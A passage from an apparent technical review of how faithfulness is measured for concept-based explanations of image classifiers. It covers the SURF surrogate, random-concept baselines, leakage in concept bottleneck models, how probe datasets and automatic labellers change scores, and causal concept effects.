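Neither logit error nor probability error is enough alone. Adding 10 to every logit gives a logit error of 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities mostly reflect the predicted class and can hide large errors on the other classes.

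### Perfect and random explanations

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure on explanations they had built themselves. The model was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of objects. Their perfect explanation was the model's final layer, with one concept per class as described above. They made a partly random explanation by keeping the vectors and drawing the importances at random between 0 and 1, and a fully random one by drawing the vectors at random too.

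SURF was compared with two earlier surrogates. One, from a method called ICE, rebuilds the activations from the concepts with a fixed formula. The other is the fitted network used to compute the completeness score, trained here to match the model's probabilities instead of the true labels. Top-1 agreement is the share of images for which the surrogate and the model rank the same class highest.

| Surrogate | Result | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
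|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted network | Top-1 agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Fitted network | Probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE reconstruction | Top-1 agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE reconstruction | Probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | Top-1 agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF | Probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The fitted network did about ten times better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Its low score with perfect concepts and its high score with random ones come from different faults.

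The 9.0% agreement is a failure of training. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the network receives the concept value for one class and returns 2,048 activations, from which the model's head computes that class's logit. A network that always gives the right logit almost certainly exists. It only has to multiply the concept value by a fixed vector u whose dot product with each class's weight vector equals the length of that weight vector. This gives 101 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which nearly always have a solution. Yeh and colleagues define their score by the best possible map, so the correct agreement here is 100%. A second version, trained to reduce the logit error directly, reached about 6% with all three explanations. This training failure is a serious problem for published scores, which all come from trained networks, but it isn't a flaw in the definition.

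The 97.6% agreement rate comes more from the concepts than from the model fitted on top of them, because random directions can preserve much of the information in the activations. The rate is still surprisingly high, since each class's logit depended on only one random number. The network's logits were off by 168 on average, although its probabilities were fairly close to the model's. An engineer who saw only the agreement rate would conclude that random directions explain the classifier.

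Using random importances didn't change the results for the fitted network or the ICE reconstruction, because neither uses importances. SURF's probability error rose to 0.862, although its surrogate still chose the model's class for 97.5% of images. The random importances probably made the logits too small. With 101 classes, a logit of 1 for the top class and 0 for every other class gives the top class a probability of only 2.6%.

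SURF passes this test partly by construction, because the perfect explanation is the SURF formula filled in with the model's own weights, so its error has to be 0. That explanation is also useless to a reader, since its 101 concepts are the classifier's own directions for its 101 classes and only restate the classifier's output.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts for each class. MCD and HU-MCD use subspaces as concepts. The sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, used 505 directions shared by all classes.

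| Method | Top-1 agreement | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |

Four methods agree with the model on about 99% of images, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same probability error as the fully random explanation, which scored 0.883 with a single concept per class.

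Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the large errors. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts for "piano" may behave unpredictably on a photograph of a crab, and SURF also counts the error in the piano logit on such images. Second, most don't require the concepts to account for the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do, but only by including a residual that can't be shown to the user, and SURF leaves that residual out.

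The units are also a problem, because ICE reports importances as TCAV scores, which are shares of images, and ConceptSHAP reports them as shares of a completeness score. Neither number was designed to be multiplied by a concept's value. A large SURF error for these methods shows that a user can't calculate the logits from what the method displays, but it doesn't show that the concepts lack the necessary information.

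The subspace methods have an advantage that the table doesn't show. SURF gives every direction in an MCD subspace its own importance, so a person might need 200 numbers instead of five to do the calculation for one class. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the surrogate be simple.

The ranking also depends on the model and the error measure. On VGG11, a classifier from the same family as VGG-16, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest logit error of the six methods tested, 0.47, but a probability error of 0.567 and a top-1 agreement of 62.4%. On a network that labels attributes in celebrity portraits, MCD had a lower logit error than the sparse autoencoder. On a model that estimates age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The model's own average error was 5.14 years.

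Adding more concepts did not reliably reduce the errors. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD did better than MCD with few concepts but worse with many, which qualifies Grobrügge and colleagues' claim that their concepts reflect the model better.

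A fitted surrogate can always ignore an extra concept, so adding one doesn't have to increase its error on the training images. SURF has to add every concept with its stated importance. If two concepts respond to nearly the same thing and each carries the full importance, SURF counts that importance twice, as would a user reading the explanation.

### What the concepts contain and what a reader can compute

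A defender of the completeness score can reply that it measures what information the concepts hold, whereas SURF measures what a reader could compute from the explanation. In the XOR model, for example, the right concepts determine every answer, but no weighted sum of them reproduces the answers. An engineer who wants to know whether her vocabulary has left something out needs a surrogate that can combine concepts in complicated ways. But if she wants to give the explanation to an inspector who will use it to follow individual decisions, a flexible surrogate hides the difficult computation the inspector would have to do.

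Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their formulation of SURF is also limited to the final layer, where the model itself is linear. At earlier layers, a linear surrogate could have a large error even with ideal concepts. They recommend testing separately whether people understand the concepts.

Random directions can match the completeness score of named concepts, and this is a stronger objection to the score than the preference for simple surrogates. Even someone who cares only about information, and not about how simple the surrogate is, has to explain why the named concepts deserve credit for the result.

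### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The dispute also applies to concept bottleneck models, although their class predictions depend only on scores for named concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a score can predict a concept correctly and still carry other information, which is the leakage seen in ELUDE's bird experiment. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on two tasks, but this would be good evidence for the vocabulary only if each score contained just what its name implies.

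Suppose a bottleneck model sorts 500 pedestrians and 500 cyclists using a single concept, "legs visible", which is true of all 1,000. The model's score for the concept is 0.95 for 450 of the pedestrians and 50 of the cyclists, perhaps because a bicycle frame tends to cover part of the leg. For everyone else it is 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept prediction is right every time. A classifier given the human labels can do no better than chance, which is 50%. A classifier given the scores can predict "pedestrian" above 0.9 and be right 90% of the time. The explanation would attribute this accuracy to "legs visible", even though the concept is true of both groups.

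*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the class y once the yes-or-no concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the example, the yes-or-no concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. The score leaves 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of a 90-to-10 chance, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

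Concept scores can carry information about the classes beyond the concepts themselves, even when they are trained without seeing the classes. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits and the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. They trained the concept scores first, then fitted a second network to predict from them whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary of each concept, and this distance follows the main direction in which the digits vary. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

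Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model received labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when both or neither are present. In the other half of cases, the answer depends on the third concept, so a model using only the true labels for the first two can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because training had put information about the third concept into the scores for the other two. Adding an unlabelled score for the missing concept didn't reliably separate that concept from the named ones.

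Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage, but not all of it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model was highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded scores. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about digit images, which vary in relatively few ways.

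*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the idea of irrelevant concepts into a general test. It ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation between their true labels and the class. Using the first concept, then the first two, and so on, it trains one classifier on the true labels and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the labels do, they contain information about the class that the labels don't.

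Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will be inaccurate unless the information gets through some other way. He also argues that users can still improve the predictions of a model with leakage by correcting its concepts, if its training included cases where all the concepts had their true values. He adds that an incomplete vocabulary can't fully explain a model's predictions even when there is no leakage.

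This is a good argument about how to build a model, but it doesn't justify the score. An explained fraction should credit "legs visible" only with the information in the label, so the extra 0.53 bits belong in the unexplained remainder, even if they help the classifier. ELUDE keeps such information there by using human labels as its surrogate's inputs.

### Random concepts in post-hoc bottlenecks

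Many recent bottleneck models start from a pretrained network. Researchers freeze the network, learn a direction in its activations for each named concept, and fit a new classifier on the resulting scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of such post-hoc bottlenecks reveals anything about the concepts.

In the first test, random directions replaced the learned ones, and only the classifier was fitted. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

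The explanation is simple algebra. Suppose a layer has two activations, a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 1, and two arbitrary concepts have the values

c_1 = 2a_1 + a_2 = 7

c_2 = a_1 − a_2 = 2

A classifier can recover a_1 as (c_1 + c_2) / 3 = 3 and a_2 as a_1 − c_2 = 1, then apply the original head. It could do this equally well if the concepts were named "wing" and "beak". A real layer may have thousands of activations, but they tend to vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts are almost always enough to recover them exactly. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the number of concepts needed still depends mainly on the dimension of the surface and only weakly on the number of activations.

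The researchers then measured the concepts directly. They call a set of concept directions faithful if it predicts the true concept labels on the task's own images as well as possible. Kumar and Ahuja's definition instead compares a surrogate with the model's outputs. Each test image showed one object with a certain shape, color and texture, such as a red striped square, so the researchers knew every image's concepts and the exact rule from concepts to the 36 classes. They could therefore replace the fitted classifier with the correct rule.

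| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with fitted classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

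With the fitted classifier, all five bottlenecks have almost perfect accuracy. When the correct rule replaces it, the bottleneck trained on abstract patterns drops to 21%, and the one that uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes written descriptions, drops to 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing. The latter's concept accuracy of 85% is weak evidence that it detects the concepts. Each concept is probably absent from most images, so always answering "absent" would score well, and Schmalwasser and colleagues note that Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts when they were present.

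Leakage can also occur when the concept predictions are correct. The bottleneck in the first row predicted the concepts correctly on every image, but a leakage measure still indicated that the fitted classifier used extra information from the scores. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the scores match their names and whether the classifier uses more information than the names imply.

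Labels can also reveal the class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that VLG-CBM, the method that uses Grounding DINO, has this problem because its concept labels depend on the class of the image. If a labeller looks for "long beak" only in pictures of certain birds, the label reveals something about the species even when the beak isn't visible. They also cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. As a remedy, they limit how many concepts contribute to a decision and compare methods at the same limit. This makes it harder to reconstruct the activations, but a single score can still leak a lot of information.

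### Controls for a credible score

The most useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with random concepts, keeping the layer, the number of concepts, the surrogate and the training the same. For human-labelled attributes, a researcher can shuffle the label lists among the images, which preserves how common each attribute is and which attributes occur together. The comparison should use new images and several random draws.

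An evaluator also needs an upper limit, which she can get by fitting the surrogate on concepts known to determine the output, such as the vision model's own final-layer directions. The fitted network that reached 9.0% would have failed this check before anyone used it to judge an explanation.

Suppose named concepts give 85% agreement with the vision model, random directions give 80%, and the upper limit is 90%. The named concepts then add 5 points, half the gap between random directions and the upper limit. Random directions alone would have given most of the 85%. If both gave 85%, the names could still be accurate, but agreement scores wouldn't distinguish the named concepts from random directions.

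To check whether the names are accurate, the researcher has to compare the concept scores with human labels on the task's own images, counting errors separately for images with and without each concept. She can then give the surrogate the labels in place of the scores. In the example of pedestrians and cyclists, accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. A fall like this suggests leakage when the concept predictions are accurate, as they are in that example. If the predictions are often wrong, accuracy may fall partly because the surrogate was fitted to incorrect scores, so she should refit it on the labels before drawing a conclusion.

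Finally, she should report the error over all classes, in both logits and probabilities. When the explanation comes with importances, she should also report the result of a fixed rule such as SURF. If the fitted surrogate does well and the fixed rule does badly, the concepts may contain the right information, but a reader who follows the stated importances will not arrive at the model's answer.

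## Whether a score holds beyond the images and labels used to compute it

Even if a vocabulary scores far better than random concepts, its score may still depend on the particular images a researcher chose. Every score is an average over some set of images, and the concept values depend on who or what labelled those images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which examines ways of scoring descriptions of single units, defines a score as a function of the network, the description and the probe dataset.

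Suppose a classifier answers "kitchen" whenever it detects a stove, and a vocabulary includes "refrigerator" but not "stove". In one set of home photographs, 95% show both objects or neither, so a rule that answers "kitchen" whenever an image shows a refrigerator agrees with the classifier 95% of the time. In a second set, which includes shops and warehouses, only 60% of the images show both or neither, so agreement falls to 60% even though the classifier and the vocabulary are the same.

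### One classifier, two probe datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of images matters. It explained one classifier, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the 365 kinds of scene in Places365, with two probe datasets, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. The paper applied three methods to each dataset: a linear surrogate fitted to human labels (as in ELUDE), the unit labels of Network Dissection, and the concept vectors of TCAV.

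The surrogate's most important concepts often changed with the dataset.

| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20K | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
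| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Pascal and ADE20K contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

Network Dissection gave 123 units a label with both ADE20K and Pascal. The main text of the study reports that 60 of them received very different labels, but the supplement lists 69, so the share is either 49% or 56%. One unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20K and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only seven of the 69 units passed the method's threshold for both labels, so units that respond to both objects probably account for few of the differences.

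That check probably misses some cases because the datasets use different words for the same object. ADE20K has the labels "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane". Of the 69 units, 13 are "bus" or "airplane" detectors when scored on Pascal, and all 13 score exactly 0 for those words on ADE20K. Any unit would score 0 if no ADE20K image carried those labels.

For TCAV, the researchers took 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images in both ADE20K and Pascal, and compared each concept's vector from one dataset with its vector from the other. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The average similarity is 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median. Both figures are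 close to zero, even though the vectors detect their concepts well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal.

### Why one concept yields different vectors

Two perpendicular vectors can still classify every image the same way. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are both 1 for images with a bed and both 0 for images without one. A vector along either activation separates the two groups perfectly. But if the head uses only the first activation, TCAV finds that the output is sensitive to the first vector and not to the second. The explanations then conflict even though both vectors classify the images correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues report results for each vector only on its own dataset. They would have had to test each one on the other dataset to find out whether their vectors also classify images differently.

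Some of the variation is sampling noise from TCAV's random counterexamples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance this adds to the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so four times as many images roughly halve the typical deviation. The TCAV score can still be unstable, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for images whose sensitivity is near zero. The number of concept images matters too, and *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 per concept.

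Two vectors for a concept will still differ with more images if the concept appears in different surroundings in each dataset. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how much a probe can depend on things other than its concept. For example, they trained a probe for "horse" on the activations of a ResNet-50 and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples, so its training images contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

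The two vectors for each concept had a mean similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity arises because the first probe's predictions determined the second one's examples. The mistaken images may also share real properties with the concept, as a cow does with a horse. But a probe that is right 81% of the time may still not have learned the concept it is named after. If it relies on fields and fences, its predictions will change when the backgrounds change.

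Scores also vary with the choice of layer. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that importance scores for the same concept are often inconsistent even between adjacent layers.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the classifier recognises these objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is doubtful if the objects are harder to learn than the room. To test whether they are harder, they trained a linear probe for each concept on the activations of a ResNet-18 and compared the probes' performance with the classifier's performance on its own classes.

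They measured both by average precision, which is high when the images that show a concept or class rank above the others. Rare concepts get lower values, so the researchers adjusted all the figures to a common frequency of 1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.

| Task | Median for concepts | Median for classes | Approximate value for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, with Broden concepts | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
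| Bird species, with 112 attributes | 2.3% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

A class might still depend on the few concepts that are easy to learn. The researchers therefore looked at the five concepts with the largest weights in Interpretable Basis Decomposition for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

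The comparison favors the classes because the classifier had a whole network trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear probe on a network trained for ImageNet, and some concepts had little more than ten example images. Using activations from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference, but that network was also trained to recognise scenes rather than objects.

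A class can also be easier to recognise than any of the concepts a model uses for it. If a classifier has nine independent cues for "bathroom", each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 90% of the time. The low figures therefore don't show that the classifier ignores toilets and bathtubs. They are better evidence that a model doesn't use concepts that can hardly be detected at all, such as many of the bird attributes. If a surrogate fitted to human labels gives such an attribute a large weight, the model is probably responding to something that accompanies the attribute.

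Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, which they treat as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The example with nine cues suggests that this rule is too strict. For "bathroom", it would remove all five concepts.

### How many concepts people can use

A person who wants to predict a model's answer from an explanation has to recognise the concepts in the image. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they thought were present. For each of four scene classes, the interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts, and participants guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group instead saw ten example images for each class.

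| Explanation | Concepts present that participants recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The accuracy figures for the concept lists assume that participants always picked the class with the highest total. The researchers chose only photographs for which this rule gives the model's answer when every concept is marked correctly. Marking every concept correctly would therefore have given 100% accuracy, but participants' mistakes made more than a third of the answers wrong.

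Longer lists made recognition worse and took more time, but they didn't make the predictions noticeably less accurate. The researchers propose a limit of 32 concepts mainly because of a second task, in which participants saw how the share of correctly explained predictions rises with the number of concepts and chose the trade-off they preferred. Among them, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64, the longest list offered. The researchers acknowledge that developers who are debugging a model might accept more. An engineer whose images already have labels also doesn't need to tick concepts by hand.

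A list short enough to use, with at most 32 concepts, may be too short to be complete. ELUDE's 29 attributes reproduced less than half of a model's predictions for 16 groups of scenes. The vocabularies of Network Dissection and Interpretable Basis Decomposition are many times longer than 32, and one explanation of "bedroom" in *Overlooked Factors* uses 37 concepts, from "bed" with a weight of 4.2 to "flower" with −0.1. Kumar and Ahuja found with SURF that adding concepts doesn't always help.

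One way to ease this conflict is to keep a long vocabulary but show only a few concepts for each prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction as long as they stay unchanged, and that would lose this guarantee if any concept were dropped. For a photograph with 20 labelled objects, the set might be just "stove" and "sink". However, the time needed to check whether a set is sufficient grows exponentially with vocabulary size.

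*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to predict a classifier's answers from explanations. It tests vocabularies of 3 to 500 concepts and finds that the best size is often very large, as long as the explanation shows only the most important concepts. This supports choosing vocabulary size and explanation length separately, though language models may cope with lists that would tire a person. A researcher who shortens explanations should report how well the displayed concepts predict the classifier's answers, because the full vocabulary's score no longer describes what the reader sees.

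### Probe images close to the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset whose images resemble the model's training images. To compare candidate datasets, they compute the same kind of ceiling as in ELUDE, the rate at which a refitted final layer matches the model's answers. For the scene classifier, the rate was 63.7% with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. It was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose training and probe images came from the same collection.

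Based on these figures, ADE20K seems to be the better choice for the scene classifier, though part of its advantage may come from having almost twice as many images as Pascal.

The most direct way to follow the advice is to label the training images, but there are usually too many for people to label, and automatic labelling takes a lot of computing time. De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling ImageNet one concept at a time with Grounding DINO would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

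### Labels from vision-language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of probe datasets using a leading image model from 2025 or 2026. More recent research has focused on whether vision-language models can supply the labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares the labels from three automatic labellers with the existing labels in three datasets. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, both averaged over concepts. Precision is the share of an automatic label's uses that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that receive the label.

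| Labeller | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity portraits | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's labels are nearly as good as the existing ones for birds but poor for portraits, where LLaVA's are best. A labeller that works well on one set of images may fail on another, so researchers have to check it on each new dataset. The study used small models to keep costs down, and its authors expect larger ones to do better.

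Precision and recall don't separate random mistakes from the consistent ones that distort a learned concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting consistent mistakes by correlating a labeller's errors with the model's activations. Random errors give a correlation near zero, but the average correlation for the three vision models they tested was between 0.142 and 0.155.

The measure distinguishes systematic from random errors, but it seems too coarse for choosing a labeller. It slightly favors Grounding DINO and ranks DINOv3 last, yet under the correct rule from concepts to classes, the Grounding DINO bottleneck fell to 4% accuracy while the DINOv3 bottleneck reached 78%. Computing the correlation also requires true labels for at least a sample.

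### When deployment differs from training

A probe dataset that resembles the training images helps show what a model learned from them, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model will behave elsewhere. Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on summer streets, and a vocabulary explains 90% of its results on similar streets. Because no probe image contains snow, the surrogate has no basis for giving "snow" a weight, and the 90% doesn't measure how well the vocabulary explains the detector's results in winter. To learn about winter, the engineer needs images of winter streets, even though they would probably give a lower ceiling and look like a worse probe dataset.

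Changing the images can also remove concepts a model relies on. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) describes a concept-based classifier, trained on photographs, that becomes less confident about apples in other visual styles because some of the expected concepts are missing. The paper proposes removing concepts specific to one style and reports better results on new styles. Removing these concepts may improve the classifier, but a model that already relies on them can't be explained without them.

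An engineer can check for a shift before anyone labels the new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell probe images from task images by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is

d = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

The distance d is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 2 if it is always right. If the concept's meaning stays the same, the concept error on the task images is at most the error on the probe images plus d/2, plus an allowance for the limited number of images. This bound is loose. A discriminator that is wrong 10% of the time gives d = 1.6, so the concept error could be up to 80 percentage points higher on the task images.

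The distance works better as a warning. In tests with four sets of synthetic images, its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9. Concept vectors learned from abstract patterns were right 98% of the time on such patterns but only 77% on the task images, and the distance between the two kinds of image was large. The engineer could compare her summer images with unlabelled winter ones in the same way. If the discriminator separates them easily, she should have people label a sample of the winter images, then recompute the explained fraction.

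## Whether predicting a model's output shows what the model uses

In the kitchen example, a refrigerator's presence predicted the classifier's answers only because refrigerators usually appeared with stoves. An attribute can even predict every answer without influencing any.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs of dogs into "husky" and "Labrador" using only fur markings. All 500 huskies stand on snow, and all 500 Labradors stand on grass. A rule that predicts "husky" whenever there is snow matches the classifier's output on all 1,000 photographs. An engineer then adds 100 photographs of huskies on grass and 100 of Labradors on snow. The snow rule fails to match the classifier on any of these 200, while a rule based on fur matches it on all of them. Across all 1,200 photographs, the snow rule still matches the classifier 83% of the time, although snow does not influence the classifier.

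Another classifier that relied only on snow would give the same answers on the first 1,000 photographs, so any score calculated from attribute labels and answers on those photographs must be the same for both classifiers. Shuffled labels and more flexible surrogates can't distinguish the classifiers either. To tell them apart, the engineer has to find photographs in which fur and snow occur separately, or change one of the two herself.

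### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's influence by what happens when someone changes it:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the model's output for image I, and E is an average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone makes the concept present and changes nothing else. Without the "do", the formula gives the ordinary difference in average output between images that happen to show the concept and images that don't. For snow in the first 1,000 photographs, the ordinary difference in "husky" answers is 1 and the causal concept effect is 0.

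To test the measure, Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single bar and trained a small classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made color a misleading clue by choosing how many bars of each orientation were red. Since they had drawn the images, they could recolor each bar and record the exact effect.

| Red bars (horizontal / vertical) | True causal effect | Estimate from generated images | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
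|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores color. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier of orientation would produce a difference of 0.20. The reported 0.21 therefore comes from the correlation between color and orientation in the dataset. TCAV scores are on a different scale, where 0.5 is neutral, but the score of 0.76 is well above that and also wrongly suggests that color influences the classifier.

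The other rows show that we can't assume a correlated attribute is harmless. When color almost always matched orientation in training, the classifier came to rely on color. A classifier trained on huskies in snow may likewise use both the fur and the snow.

Real photographs can't be redrawn with a concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates an image from a class, a concept value and a list of random numbers. They generated pairs of images to compare by switching the concept value while keeping the class and random numbers fixed. The estimates in the table come from these pairs. A variant that started from existing images and generated only their altered versions was much less accurate, giving an estimate of 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58.

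They found a similar pattern when they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object was in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, the true effect was 0.694, the estimate from generated pairs was 0.651, and the difference without intervention was 0.841. They had no true value for blond hair in celebrity portraits, so they compared their estimates with those from another image generator. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence, since both may change more than the hair.

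Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator. Switching the class should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless random label should have almost none. On colored digits, switching the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and switching the random label had an effect of 0.003. They point out that a generator can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate.

Even a correct average can miss a concept's influence. In the XOR model, the increases and decreases in output cancel out, so the causal concept effect of every concept is 0. Averaging the absolute changes would give 1.

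The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept alone, which may be impossible or may not be what the engineer wants. In the causal model of portraits in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a person older also makes gray hair and glasses more likely. If the engineer lets the hair turn gray, she measures the full effect of age. If she keeps it brown, she measures only the effect of age that doesn't pass through hair color. Both measurements are legitimate, but she has to say which one she made.

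### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers often test concepts by removing them from the activations instead of editing images. They adapted these tests from methods that rank pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the deletion test, which sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero step by step and records how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

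Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, apply both tests to discovered concepts. Their method approximates a class's activations A as U Wᵀ, where the columns of W are concept vectors, U says how strongly each concept is present, and neither contains negative numbers. It minimises

½ |A − U Wᵀ|² + λ × KL(original class probabilities, class probabilities from U Wᵀ)

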